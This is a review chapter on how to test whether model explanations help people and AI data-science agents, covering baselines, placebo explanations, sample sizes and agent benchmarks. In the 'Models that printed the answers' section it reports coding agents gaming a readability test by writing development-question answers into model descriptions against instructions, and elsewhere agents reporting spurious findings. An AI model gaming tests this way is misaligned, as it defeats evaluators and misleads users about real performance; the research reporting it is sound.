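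Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, advise experimenters to compare people who have the model's output and an explanation with people who have the output alone. Otherwise, the explanation gets credit for any benefit of the output itself. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, cite a trial in which anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in patients' blood oxygen better with a system that displayed risk scores and SHAP explanations than with no system. Nobody saw the scores alone, so the trial can't show what the explanations added.

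Explanations can seem more helpful than they are if a study has no group that sees only the AI's recommendations. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), 102 online participants judged from photographs of 24 meals whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. Some also saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. People without the AI answered 46% of the questions correctly, people with only its recommendations 68%, and people with recommendations and explanations 74%. Without the recommendations-only group, the explanations would have seemed to add 28 points instead of 6.

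Experimenters can also compare the same person's answers before and after an explanation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered after seeing a prediction and again after seeing an explanation of it. Their accuracy stayed at 33.7% when the prediction was wrong and went from 64.8% to 62.0% when it was right. This design needs fewer people, but participants who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

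The baseline should include any simple information that could replace the explanation. In *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues, 2024), 139 people judged whether a model had classified images correctly. For each image, they saw the true label and either a heatmap from one of five explanation methods or the model's confidence in its top three guesses. They were right 70% of the time with the confidence scores and 53% to 60% with the heatmaps, where guessing would give 50%. Most classifiers produce confidence scores anyway, so a heatmap is worth adding only if it helps people more than those scores do.

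### Placebo explanations

People may do better with an explanation because it makes them pay attention, or because something else on the screen gives the answer away. Experimenters can check for this with a placebo, which looks like an explanation but contains no information about the model.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested one such assumption on 796 crowdworkers. In each of ten comparisons, participants chose which of two models would predict Airbnb listing prices more accurately in practice. The team had trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. They tested both in New York, so the New York model was always the right answer. Participants saw a bar chart of each model's most important inputs. The bars came from SHAP, a linear model (ridge or lasso), or random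 numbers.

| Source of the bars | Correct overall | With 19 inputs | With 8 further inputs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 61.6% | 52.6% | 69.5% |
| Lasso | 54.2% | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| Ridge | 50.9% | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Random numbers | 54.8% | 49.5% | 60.2% |

With the larger set of inputs, people using SHAP scored 19.5 points above guessing, but only 9.3 points above people shown the placebo, which was random bars. The screen also displayed each model's error on the listing. Always picking the model with the smaller error would have been right 5 times out of 10 with the smaller set and 6 times out of 10 with the larger one, which almost exactly matches the scores of people shown random bars. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people did this despite instructions not to, but the researchers did not test the idea.

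Ridge did 13.5 points worse than the placebo with the larger set, so a genuine explanation can be worse than a meaningless one. However, the ridge and lasso charts described different models from the SHAP charts, which may account for some of the differences. Everyone saw a chart, so the experiment also can't show whether random bars help or hurt compared with no chart.

### The real task, and the people who do it

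Before their experiment on judging meals, Buçinca and colleagues ran a proxy task with 183 other people. These participants saw the same meals with the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. Both experiments used two kinds of explanation. One showed four meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

On the proxy task, people scored 64% whether the explanation showed similar meals or listed ingredients, and 62% of them preferred the similar meals. When people had to judge the fat content themselves, 63% preferred the ingredient lists. Yet when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly more often with similar meals (63%) than with ingredient lists (48%). In one case, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the pictures of similar meals made the error easy to see.

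An evaluator who relied on the proxy task would therefore have found no difference in performance and been wrong about which explanation people would prefer. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because the proxy task forces people to study the explanation, while people making a decision can ignore it. They also had eleven people do the real task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task. Thinking aloud may have made them engage with the explanations more than they normally would.

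Two trials of fraud detection show that the results of such tests depend heavily on how realistic the conditions are. In one, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues had three professional fraud analysts review real online purchases. The analysts were most accurate with the purchase data alone. They became faster but much less accurate when they also saw a model's fraud score, and they recovered some of the lost accuracy when the score came with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter.

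Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the trial with the same analysts, the same merchant and new purchases. Martin and colleagues compared the results of this new trial with simulated analysts. Half of the purchases in the earlier trial were fraudulent, whereas the new trial kept the actual rate of 15% among purchases that the merchant sends for review. Analysts could now escalate a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Each condition had 500 purchases instead of 200 or 300. The new trial also had two placebos, one that highlighted random inputs and one that highlighted irrelevant inputs, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

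The new trial also measured errors in money. The main score was

share of revenue lost = (cost of wrong decisions) / (value of all legitimate purchases, including future custom).

Approving a fraudulent purchase of $100 counted as a loss of $300, because fraud attracts more fraud and penalties from card companies. Blocking a legitimate purchase of $100 counted as a loss of $80. This combined an average loss of half the purchase ($50) with a 10% chance of losing $300 in future business ($30).

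| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per purchase | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Data, score and random inputs | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
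| Data, score and irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The score saved analysts almost half a minute per purchase. None of the explanations significantly changed the revenue lost, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made analysts significantly slower. The placebos did about as well as the real methods. LIME had the highest accuracy but also the largest loss of revenue, so the choice of measure matters. Approving every purchase would give an accuracy of about 85%, better than the analysts in any condition.

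Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change removed the apparent benefit. They also showed the explanations in a fixed order, with SHAP first and the placebos last, by which time the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations. Using the true fraud rate meant that 500 purchases included only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of these with the score alone and 38% to 41% with the three explanation methods. A merchant would care about a drop of that size, but with so few frauds it could easily be due to chance.

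### New cases, including ones the model gets wrong

In simulatability experiments, an explanation can also contain the answer, as LIME's display nearly does. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this problem by explaining one set of cases and testing people on another.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some worked with a model that labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and others with a model that predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Participants first studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the output for the new cases again. In a separate counterfactual test, they saw a case and the model's prediction for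 it, then predicted the model's output for an edited version. They did this once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with one.

Hase and Bansal also used equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions. The film review model was right 81% of the time, so on an ordinary sample, someone who always gave the review's true label would score 81% while knowing nothing about the model. Participants had to answer every question, because skipping would make a method that gives precise rules for only a few cases look better than it is.

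The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the margin of error for a 95% interval. The first two columns of results combine the two tests, and the last two combine the two datasets.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records | New cases | Edited cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors (a short rule) | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
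| Prototype (a similar typical case) | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary (edits that flip the prediction) | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| All four together | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Two of the 20 results are statistically significant: LIME on census records and prototypes on edited cases. With 20 tests at the 5% level, we would expect about one significant result even if no explanation had any effect. Practice may also have contributed, since everyone saw the same cases twice and nobody went through both rounds without explanations.

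An accurate explanation may not help people predict what a model will do when its input changes. For example, the model rated the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the Anchors rule gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and provided no information about the new prediction.

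The study by Labarta and colleagues shows how an unbalanced sample of predictions could mislead. People with SHAP heatmaps usually concluded that the model was wrong. They recognised 78% of its incorrect predictions but only 34% of its correct ones. SHAP would have beaten every other method, including the confidence scores, if the trial had used only incorrect predictions, and would have come last if it had used only correct ones. Labarta and colleagues used equal numbers of both, so SHAP's overall score of 56% can be compared with a guessing rate of 50%.

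People may also succeed without using the explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an image experiment in which participants often did well even when the heatmap highlighted the wrong area, probably because they could recognise the object themselves.

### Performance instead of ratings

Ratings have been a poor guide to performance, though they are easy to collect. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model made its prediction. On film reviews, the 95% interval for the effect of raising a rating from 4 to 5 ran from a fall of 2.9 percentage points in participants' accuracy to a rise of 5.2. The interval for census records was almost the same. The combination of all four explanations was among the highest rated, but it produced no clear gain in accuracy.

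The fraud analysts became more confident without doing better. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone, 24% with the score, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, the method with the largest loss of revenue. The extra confidence did not show in their behaviour, since they did not escalate significantly fewer purchases with explanations than with the score alone.

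Some positive results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, because they rely on participants' own ratings. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method that chooses which settings to try next when each trial is slow or expensive. Participants reported less mental effort with explanations, and those who received them as rules rated their own performance at 53 out of 100, up from 34. Less effort is a benefit if the work stays equally good, but these ratings can't establish that it does.

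### How many people a trial needs

Suppose analysts make the right decision 70% of the time without an explanation and 75% of the time with one. The standard formula for the number of decisions in each group, or arm, of a trial is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. For a significance level of 5%, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists, z₂ is 0.84. This gives

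n = 2.80² × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250 decisions per arm.

The formula assumes that decisions are independent, but decisions by one person tend to be alike, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person makes m decisions and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many decisions. With 20 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so each arm needs about 3,600 decisions, or 181 people.

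| Accuracy without and with the explanation | Independent decisions per arm | People per arm, 20 decisions each |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 72% | 8,080 | 1,170 |
| 70% and 75% | 1,250 | 181 |
| 70% and 80% | 290 | 43 |
| 70% and 90% | 59 | 9 |

Longer sessions don't greatly reduce the number of people needed. With 100 decisions each, the trial in the second row would still need 136 people per arm, and no number of decisions would bring that below 125. Having each person work on some cases with the explanation and others without it would reduce the number more, because differences in skill would mostly cancel out. With ten cases of each kind, about 110 people in total could replace the 362 in two separate arms. This works only if the explanation helps everyone by a similar amount and people don't apply what they learned from it to the cases without it.

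Estimating how much an explanation could improve accuracy helps experimenters plan a trial. In the earlier example, unaided analysts were right 72% of the time, and an ideal reasoner could reach 81% by combining their verdicts with the explanation. Detecting this nine-point gain takes about 50 people per arm. If real analysts improved only to 74%, detecting the difference would take about 1,120 per arm. Guo and colleagues suggest that experimenters first run a pilot without explanations to learn what people already know and choose explanations that add to it.

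### What a small null result means

Davis and colleagues write that the hypothesis that an explanation is useful "is falsified when there is no significant difference" between people with and without it. This is wrong because, based on the numbers above, a trial with 20 people per arm would usually miss a five-point gain.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning, excluded one who had misunderstood the directions, and divided the rest among seven conditions, with about six people in each. In the model selection task, participants compared two models that were supposed to detect buses and trains, but the team had trained one on mislabelled images, so it detected cars, vans and trucks instead. Participants saw 32 examples, then said which model was more likely to be right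 about each of 12 new images and which they would deploy in three situations. In the counterfactual task, they said whether a model's prediction would change when part of an image was blurred.

One group saw no explanations. The others saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad, GradCAM or an "oracle", either with the examples only or with the test images too. The team designed the oracle's artificial heatmaps to point to the right answer. In the selection task, the difference between the two models' oracle heatmaps always showed which model was right.

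| Explanation, shown with examples and test images | Model selection | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| GradCAM | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences was significant at the 0.0083 level, which the team used because they made six comparisons per task. But the oracle's gain was 7.8 points in model selection (95% interval about −5 to 21) and 11 points in the counterfactual task (about −5 to 27). If the true gain in model selection were 7.8 points, a study of this size would have only about a 7% chance of a significant result. These figures, like the study's own intervals, treat all of a person's answers as independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

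People in the study failed to use most of what the oracle offered. Someone who understood it could have answered every question about individual images correctly, but participants scored 75.6%, which is far below that even with a wide margin of error. The study can't show that the oracle is useless, however. Im and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect very small improvements, but it could easily have missed large ones too.

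The explanations also had mixed effects on participants' written descriptions. In the selection task, 42% of people with the oracle mentioned that one model reacted to cars, compared with 17% of people with no explanation. In the counterfactual task, 83% of people without explanations noticed that blurring never changed a negative prediction, compared with 33% of people with the oracle and 13% with the other heatmaps. Some people seem to have studied each heatmap so closely that they missed this simple pattern.

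We can conclude that an explanation adds nothing worthwhile only if the whole interval lies below the smallest gain that would matter. The sentiment experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed meet this standard for most purposes, because their intervals exclude gains of more than about two points. The fraud trial does not meet it, at least for the share of fraud caught.

Small samples also distort positive results. For LIME on census records, a change had to reach about nine points to be significant. If LIME's true effect were five points, every significant estimate would have been much too high, so the 11 points that Hase and Bansal report may well overstate the effect.

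The gain from explanations in the experiment on meals is also less certain than it looks. Only 19 people saw recommendations without explanations, and the analysis treated their answers as independent. If answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the six-point gain would not be significant (p would be about 0.18 instead of 0.02). However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so the gain is less likely to be due to chance.

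### When explanations helped

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest summary of experiments on people working with AI, covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The effect size is Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether people saw an explanation made no significant difference.

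This is weak evidence against explanations, because the main comparison is between a person working with the AI and whichever of the two does better alone. As with the heatmaps for deceptive reviews, an explanation can improve people's decisions and still leave them less accurate than the AI. The experiments also varied enormously, and Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few to test whether explanations work better under some combinations of conditions.

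The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments tested two tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were correct 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People who are good at a task may also be better at judging when to overrule the AI.

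Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 370 effect sizes and suggest that explanations work when people can learn from the outcomes. Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the correct answer after each case. With explanations but no such feedback, people working with the AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). Feedback made no clear difference when there were no explanations.

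It makes sense that feedback would help people use explanations, because they need to find out which explanations go with mistakes. This also fits the experiment on filled-in ages by Chen, Johnson and colleagues, where people practised with feedback and then did much better with SHAP than without it. But only 24 effect sizes combined explanations with feedback, and no study compared people with and without feedback on the same task. Berger and colleagues call their evidence tentative. The fraud analysts get feedback at work but received none during the trial, and they mentioned this difference in interviews.

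More persuasive explanations don't seem to help people outperform an AI. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only an AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar among people given neutral explanations and lower among people given explanations that varied in how persuasive they were meant to be. This analysis was exploratory, but the result is what we would expect if persuasion makes people accept bad advice along with good.

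The clearest recent success came from training a model to write explanations that lead people to correct decisions. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked people to tell whether a short text was written by a person or an AI. They first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who read each text with a few hints written by commercial language models about what to look for. People who used these hints were right only 51.3% of the time. The hints tended to point out signs of human authorship whether a person or an AI had written the text, and people recognised only 41% of the AI texts.

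The team used these decisions to train a simulator, S, that estimates how likely a reader is to choose each answer. They then trained a language model to write hints e for a text x with the reward

r = log S(a = y | x, e),

where a is the reader's answer and y is the correct one. The reward is highest when the simulator expects the reader to be right. In a randomised experiment with new hints, people were right 63.8% of the time, compared with 50.2% for people who saw only the text and 55.2% for people with the best competing explanations. Hints from a model trained on simulated decisions instead of human ones did more than 8 points worse. The method also worked on a second task, identifying a politician's party from a speech, where accuracy reached 61.7%, over 10 points more than with hints from an untrained model.

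This is strong evidence that explanations can improve decisions when a developer trains them for that purpose. It is weaker evidence that explanations add anything to a prediction, because participants saw the hints without the model's prediction. Language models are good at this task on their own, and hints from a model that has correctly classified a text as AI-written may simply reveal its prediction. To test this, Shu and colleagues would need to compare people who see only the prediction with people who also see the hints.

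## Testing explanations with AI agents that analyse data

The participants in the experiments so far were people, or programs that stood in for people, but the analyst may now itself be a program. A data-science agent is a language model that writes and runs code, reads the results and chooses its next step, so the user only has to supply data and a question. Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*, reviewed 45 of these agents and sorted their work into six stages, including interpretation and explanation. An agent may therefore read the coefficients and importance scores that a person used to read. The health researcher could give an agent her patient records and the discharge model, and ask whether the model's probabilities are a fair measure of risk.

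Agents and people need different things from an explanation. Most explanation software draws plots for people, while an agent works mainly with text. An agent can read a very long table without getting tired, but it may make mistakes when it does arithmetic without running code. If it can also run the trained model without limit, SHAP scores and printed equations can only save it work or prevent mistakes.

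Tests with agents are also much cheaper than tests with people. In the largest project so far, language models answered about 38,000 questions about regression models. At 20 questions per person, the same test would have needed about 1,900 people.

### Evolving models that an agent can read

In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents invent regression models (models that predict a number) that are both accurate and readable as text. The agent starts with code that fits a simple model to data, makes predictions and prints the fitted model. It edits this code, runs a program that scores the new model for accuracy and readability, records the scores and tries another idea. It typically does this for 50 to 200 rounds. The team told it to build new kinds of model instead of adjusting known ones. Nine runs with two agents, Claude Code and Codex, produced 467 working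 models.

To score accuracy, the program fits each model to 65 small datasets and ranks the models by their prediction errors on new rows. The team rescaled each model's average rank to run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

Readability is the share of questions that another language model, GPT-4o, answers correctly when it is given only the printed model. This automates the simulatability studies done with people. Some questions ask which inputs matter, what the model predicts for a particular case, how a change in an input affects the prediction, or which input would produce a given prediction. Others concern the model's structure or its behaviour on curved and stepped relationships. Of the 200 questions, the coding agents worked with 43, and the team held back the other 157.

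One example uses ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its coefficients small. The program generates artificial data from y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, with a third input, x₂, that has no effect. The fitted model prints

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01.

A typical question asks what the model predicts when x₀ = 2 and the other inputs are 0. The answer is 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97, and the program accepts any answer close enough. GPT-4o passed three of the four questions that the paper shows for this model. It failed the one that gives a prediction of 8.50 and asks which x₀ produces it. The equation is sufficient to answer this, but the reader has to solve it for x₀. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, for instance, the answer is (8.50 − 1.97 − 0.01) / 2.98 = 2.19. A small decision tree would make this kind of question easier because its text lists the possible predictions.

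An agent that could run code would solve the equation in one line. The readability score therefore measures what a language model can work out by reading, which may be much less than an agent could find out by running code.

The average score also hides large differences between questions. Across all the models, GPT-4o named the most important input 97% of the time and gave the sign and size of an input's effect 76% of the time, but it found the input needed for a target prediction only 25% of the time. The health researcher wants to know the direction of the asthma effect, so the 76% is more relevant to her than the overall score.

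### Why the trade-off became milder

Singh and colleagues compared the evolved models with 16 standard ones, from linear regression and decision trees to neural networks. None of the standard models was both accurate and easy to read, but some of the evolved models did well on both. The readability scores here come from the 157 held-out questions.

| Model | Origin | Accuracy rank (lower is better) | Readability |
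|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, a neural network for tables | Standard | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| HingeEBM | Evolved | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | Evolved | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| HingeGAM | Evolved | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Ordinary linear regression | Standard | between 0.60 and 0.82 | 0.69 |

HingeEBM is almost as accurate as TabPFN and about as readable as linear regression (the difference of 0.02 is about three questions). It achieves this partly by leaving some of the model out of the text. It first fits a set of straight-line segments, then adds a more flexible model to correct the remaining errors if they contain enough of a pattern. The text shows only the first part, simplified to one slope per input.

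In the paper's own example, which uses artificial data, the slope for x₂ is 0.3 below zero and 1.5 above it, but the printed equation has a slope of 1.54 everywhere. An agent that relied on the text would predict that the outcome falls by 1.54 when x₂ falls from 0 to −1, when the true figure is 0.3. The text also has the heading "Ridge Regression", although HingeEBM is a different kind of model.

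HingeEBM is one of several models that make predictions with components they do not print. Of the ten evolved models that Singh and colleagues selected for release, at least four of the five most accurate do this. The trade-off between accuracy and readability became milder partly because the accuracy score measures the whole program, while the readability score mostly measures the printed part. The readability questions use artificial data, and the hidden part may have little effect on predictions when the data are simple. It may have much more effect on real data, but the readability score would not reflect that.

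### Models that printed the answers

Some cases of gaming the readability test were more obvious. Some evolved models printed the answers to the 43 development questions as part of their description, although the team had told the coding agents not to write down answers without building a real model. These models scored highly on those questions and much lower on the 157 held-out ones. Most of the clearest cases came from Codex at its highest effort setting.

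For the remaining models, the two scores correlated at 0.65, which Singh and colleagues take as evidence that most of the improvement was genuine. This correlation makes the test look better than it is, because removing the models with the largest gaps between the two scores was bound to raise it. The held-out scores are better evidence. For future work, the team suggests keeping the questions behind an interface so that the coding agent never sees them.

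The scores also depend on which language model reads the text. When GPT-5.4 read the printed text of 41 models, its scores correlated at 0.83 with GPT-4o's but were often lower. HingeEBM's score fell to 0.50, and the scores for TabPFN and InterpretML's GAM fell to about zero. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the text lacked the necessary information, whereas GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right. When the team repeated the whole search with GPT-5.4 as the reader, the coding agent favoured linear models and compact trees over the segmented and additive models that had done well with GPT-4o.

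### Whether readable models improve an analysis

A readability score is a proxy, so Singh and colleagues also tested the models on complete analyses. They used *BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from research questions and data in published papers and textbooks. One question is whether referees give more red cards to footballers with darker skin. Eleven trained analysts worked on the questions independently and then reviewed one another's decisions, so the benchmark records several defensible approaches to each question. The published version has 12 datasets, but Singh and colleagues used 13.

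Four agents analysed every dataset, first with standard statistical software and then with the ten evolved models as well. GPT-4o compared each analysis with the experts' and marked it from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity.

| Agent | Standard tools | With evolved models | Improvement | Share of the gap to 10 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 73% | 56% |
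| Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47% | 55% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32% | 52% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 8% | 34% |

The strongest agent gained the least, partly because it had less room to improve, but it also closed a smaller share of the gap. An even stronger agent might gain less. The paper reports that every agent improved on all 13 datasets, but its detailed results show one exception, where Copilot with Sonnet fell from 7.9 to 7.7.

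The agents might have improved only because the new prompt directed them to a particular package of interpretable models. To check, the team ran two control conditions that kept the wording but named an existing package instead, either imodels or InterpretML. The scores of the two Copilot agents changed by between −2.4% and +3.4%, within the margin of error, so naming a package can't explain their large gains. Codex improved by about 2.8% with either package, so the prompt may account for about a third of its 8% gain.

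The controls do not isolate the effect of the explanation. The agents in the main condition received new models, new printed descriptions and a guide to using them, and any of these could have helped. A stricter experiment would give every agent the same evolved models and guide, but give half of the agents an ordinary printout instead of the readable text. The agents also received the ten models as one package, so the results do not show whether the more readable models helped more.

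### Relying on a language model as judge

GPT-4o assigned the marks. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this may introduce bias, but point out that it had expert analyses to compare with. Those analyses make judging easier, but perhaps not enough to make the marks reliable. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models agreed with people about broad qualities of an explanation but were weaker at checking numbers.

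BLADE was also poorly suited to testing interpretation. Its original scoring compared an agent's variables, data preparation and statistical model with the experts' choices. Gu and colleagues state that it does not evaluate how agents interpret results, because interpretation can be subjective. But interpretation is where the evolved models seem to have helped. In data on mortgage applications, for instance, HingeEBM's printed coefficients led agents to report a small effect of gender on approval, and the first Copilot agent's score rose from 4.6 to 8.6. In a study of contests between groups of monkeys, agents began to report the direction of effects, not just whether they were significant, and two agents gained 2.7 points for completeness. A judge could easily reward a fuller report even if its conclusion was no better supported. Having human experts mark some of the reports blind would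 help to show whether the conclusions had improved.

### Whether text that suits agents suits people

Singh and colleagues leave this question to future studies with people. There are reasons to expect people and AI agents to differ. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people understood the plots of a GAM better than SHAP plots. When printed as text, a GAM from the same software was among the least readable models for GPT-5.4, probably because the text contains long tables that a plot would show as curves. A short equation might suit both people and agents, but it could mislead both if it hides part of the model.

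Language models can also rate explanations in place of people. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate the output of SHAP, LIME and three other methods for eight qualities, from the point of view of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user. Its ratings correlated reasonably well with human ratings (0.69), but people's ratings of explanations have been a poor guide to how well they perform with them. One of the eight qualities was faithfulness, which the language model had to judge from the explanation and a description of the task.

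More runs do not fix a mismatch between agents and people. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 responses from a language model reproduced 93% of the comparisons between explanations that it made with all the data, and 300 reproduced 97%. These figures measure how stable the language model's own ranking is, and a stable ranking can still differ from the human one.

### Checking what an agent concludes

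An agent may reach a different conclusion each time it analyses the same data, so a comparison of explanations can pick up random variation. An agent may also report a finding where there is none. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) develops two checks for these problems and applies them to 11 BLADE datasets, with a version of Codex as the agent. The agent answered each research question on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

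The team ran the agent 100 times on the real data and 100 times on data with each column shuffled independently, which destroys any relationship between the columns. In both sets of runs they made changes that should not affect a careful analyst, such as adding irrelevant columns, hiding the column names or stating a strong belief about the answer. They also swapped column names, which could lead an analyst who trusted the labels to study the wrong variable. But the type of change accounted for less than 6% of the variation in answers on every dataset.

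The Yes check asks whether the average answer on the real data is significantly above 50. The Overlap check compares the distribution of answers on real data, f, with the distribution on shuffled data, f₀:

overlap = ∫ min(f(x), f₀(x)) dx.

An overlap of 0 means the agent's answers to real and shuffled data are completely separate, and 1 means they are identical. The team required an overlap below 0.2.

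Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. The remaining dataset, on class sizes in Californian schools, passed the Yes check with an average of 55.8 but failed the overlap check with 0.28. Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a yes is poorly supported in six of the 11 datasets. In five of these the agent's average answer was no, so it was not usually wrong. But on every dataset at least one run produced a yes, so a user who ran the agent once might have received that answer. When the agent found strong relationships in shuffled data, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one.

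Repeating an analysis is a better way to judge how stable its conclusion is than asking an agent. A second agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how often a repeat would give a more positive answer, but its estimates correlated only weakly with the true frequencies (0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data). Five to ten runs were enough to classify most datasets correctly, though the mortgage data needed about 100 because the average answer was only 53.5. The mortgage data also failed the Yes check under a stricter version of the test, which required the signal to be stronger than 1% of the variance. This is a reason for caution about the higher marks agents received for reporting a gender effect in the same data.

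Human analysts vary too. When 29 teams analysed the data on red cards, 76% of their reports supported the answer yes, compared with 86% of the agent's analyses, and the human answers were more spread out. But a user can change an agent's conclusions with a few words. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that agents assigned different personas often reached opposite conclusions from the same data, each matching its persona's beliefs. On immigration data that 42 human teams had analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between human analysts with different ideologies. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports similar differences between agents with different models and personas, and notes that the conflicting analyses can each be defensible. An experimenter who describes the agent as a sceptical auditor in one condition and a helpful assistant in another could mistake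 the effect of the role for the effect of an explanation.

### Helping people check and correct an agent

If an agent does the analysis, its user needs an explanation of what it did. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that reads a data-science agent's log while the agent works and summarises each step at five levels of detail, from a title to the full code. The system also flags suspicious steps, suggests repairs and can write a short program to check a result. The user can drag a step into a chat window to ask about it or have the agent redo it.

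The team tested MUSE with 15 people, who each did two tasks, such as predicting food delivery times, with 30 minutes per task. Five used MUSE, five saw the agent's raw log, and five used a version of DiLLS, an earlier system that summarises the log in layers. DiLLS users received the same kind of warnings but could not act on them within the system.

| | Raw log | DiLLS | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
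| Tasks completed correctly | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Average minutes per task | 26.2 | 18.6 | 17.0 |
| Warnings fixed per person | no warnings | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Average confidence in the result | 4.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 |

MUSE looks very useful compared with a raw log, but it was no better than DiLLS at helping people complete tasks, and the difference in time was not significant (p = 0.88). With only ten tasks per condition, the study could easily have missed a real difference. MUSE users fixed significantly more warnings, but more than half of the warnings concerned unverified assumptions about how the data was organised, and the study does not show that fixing them improved the analyses.

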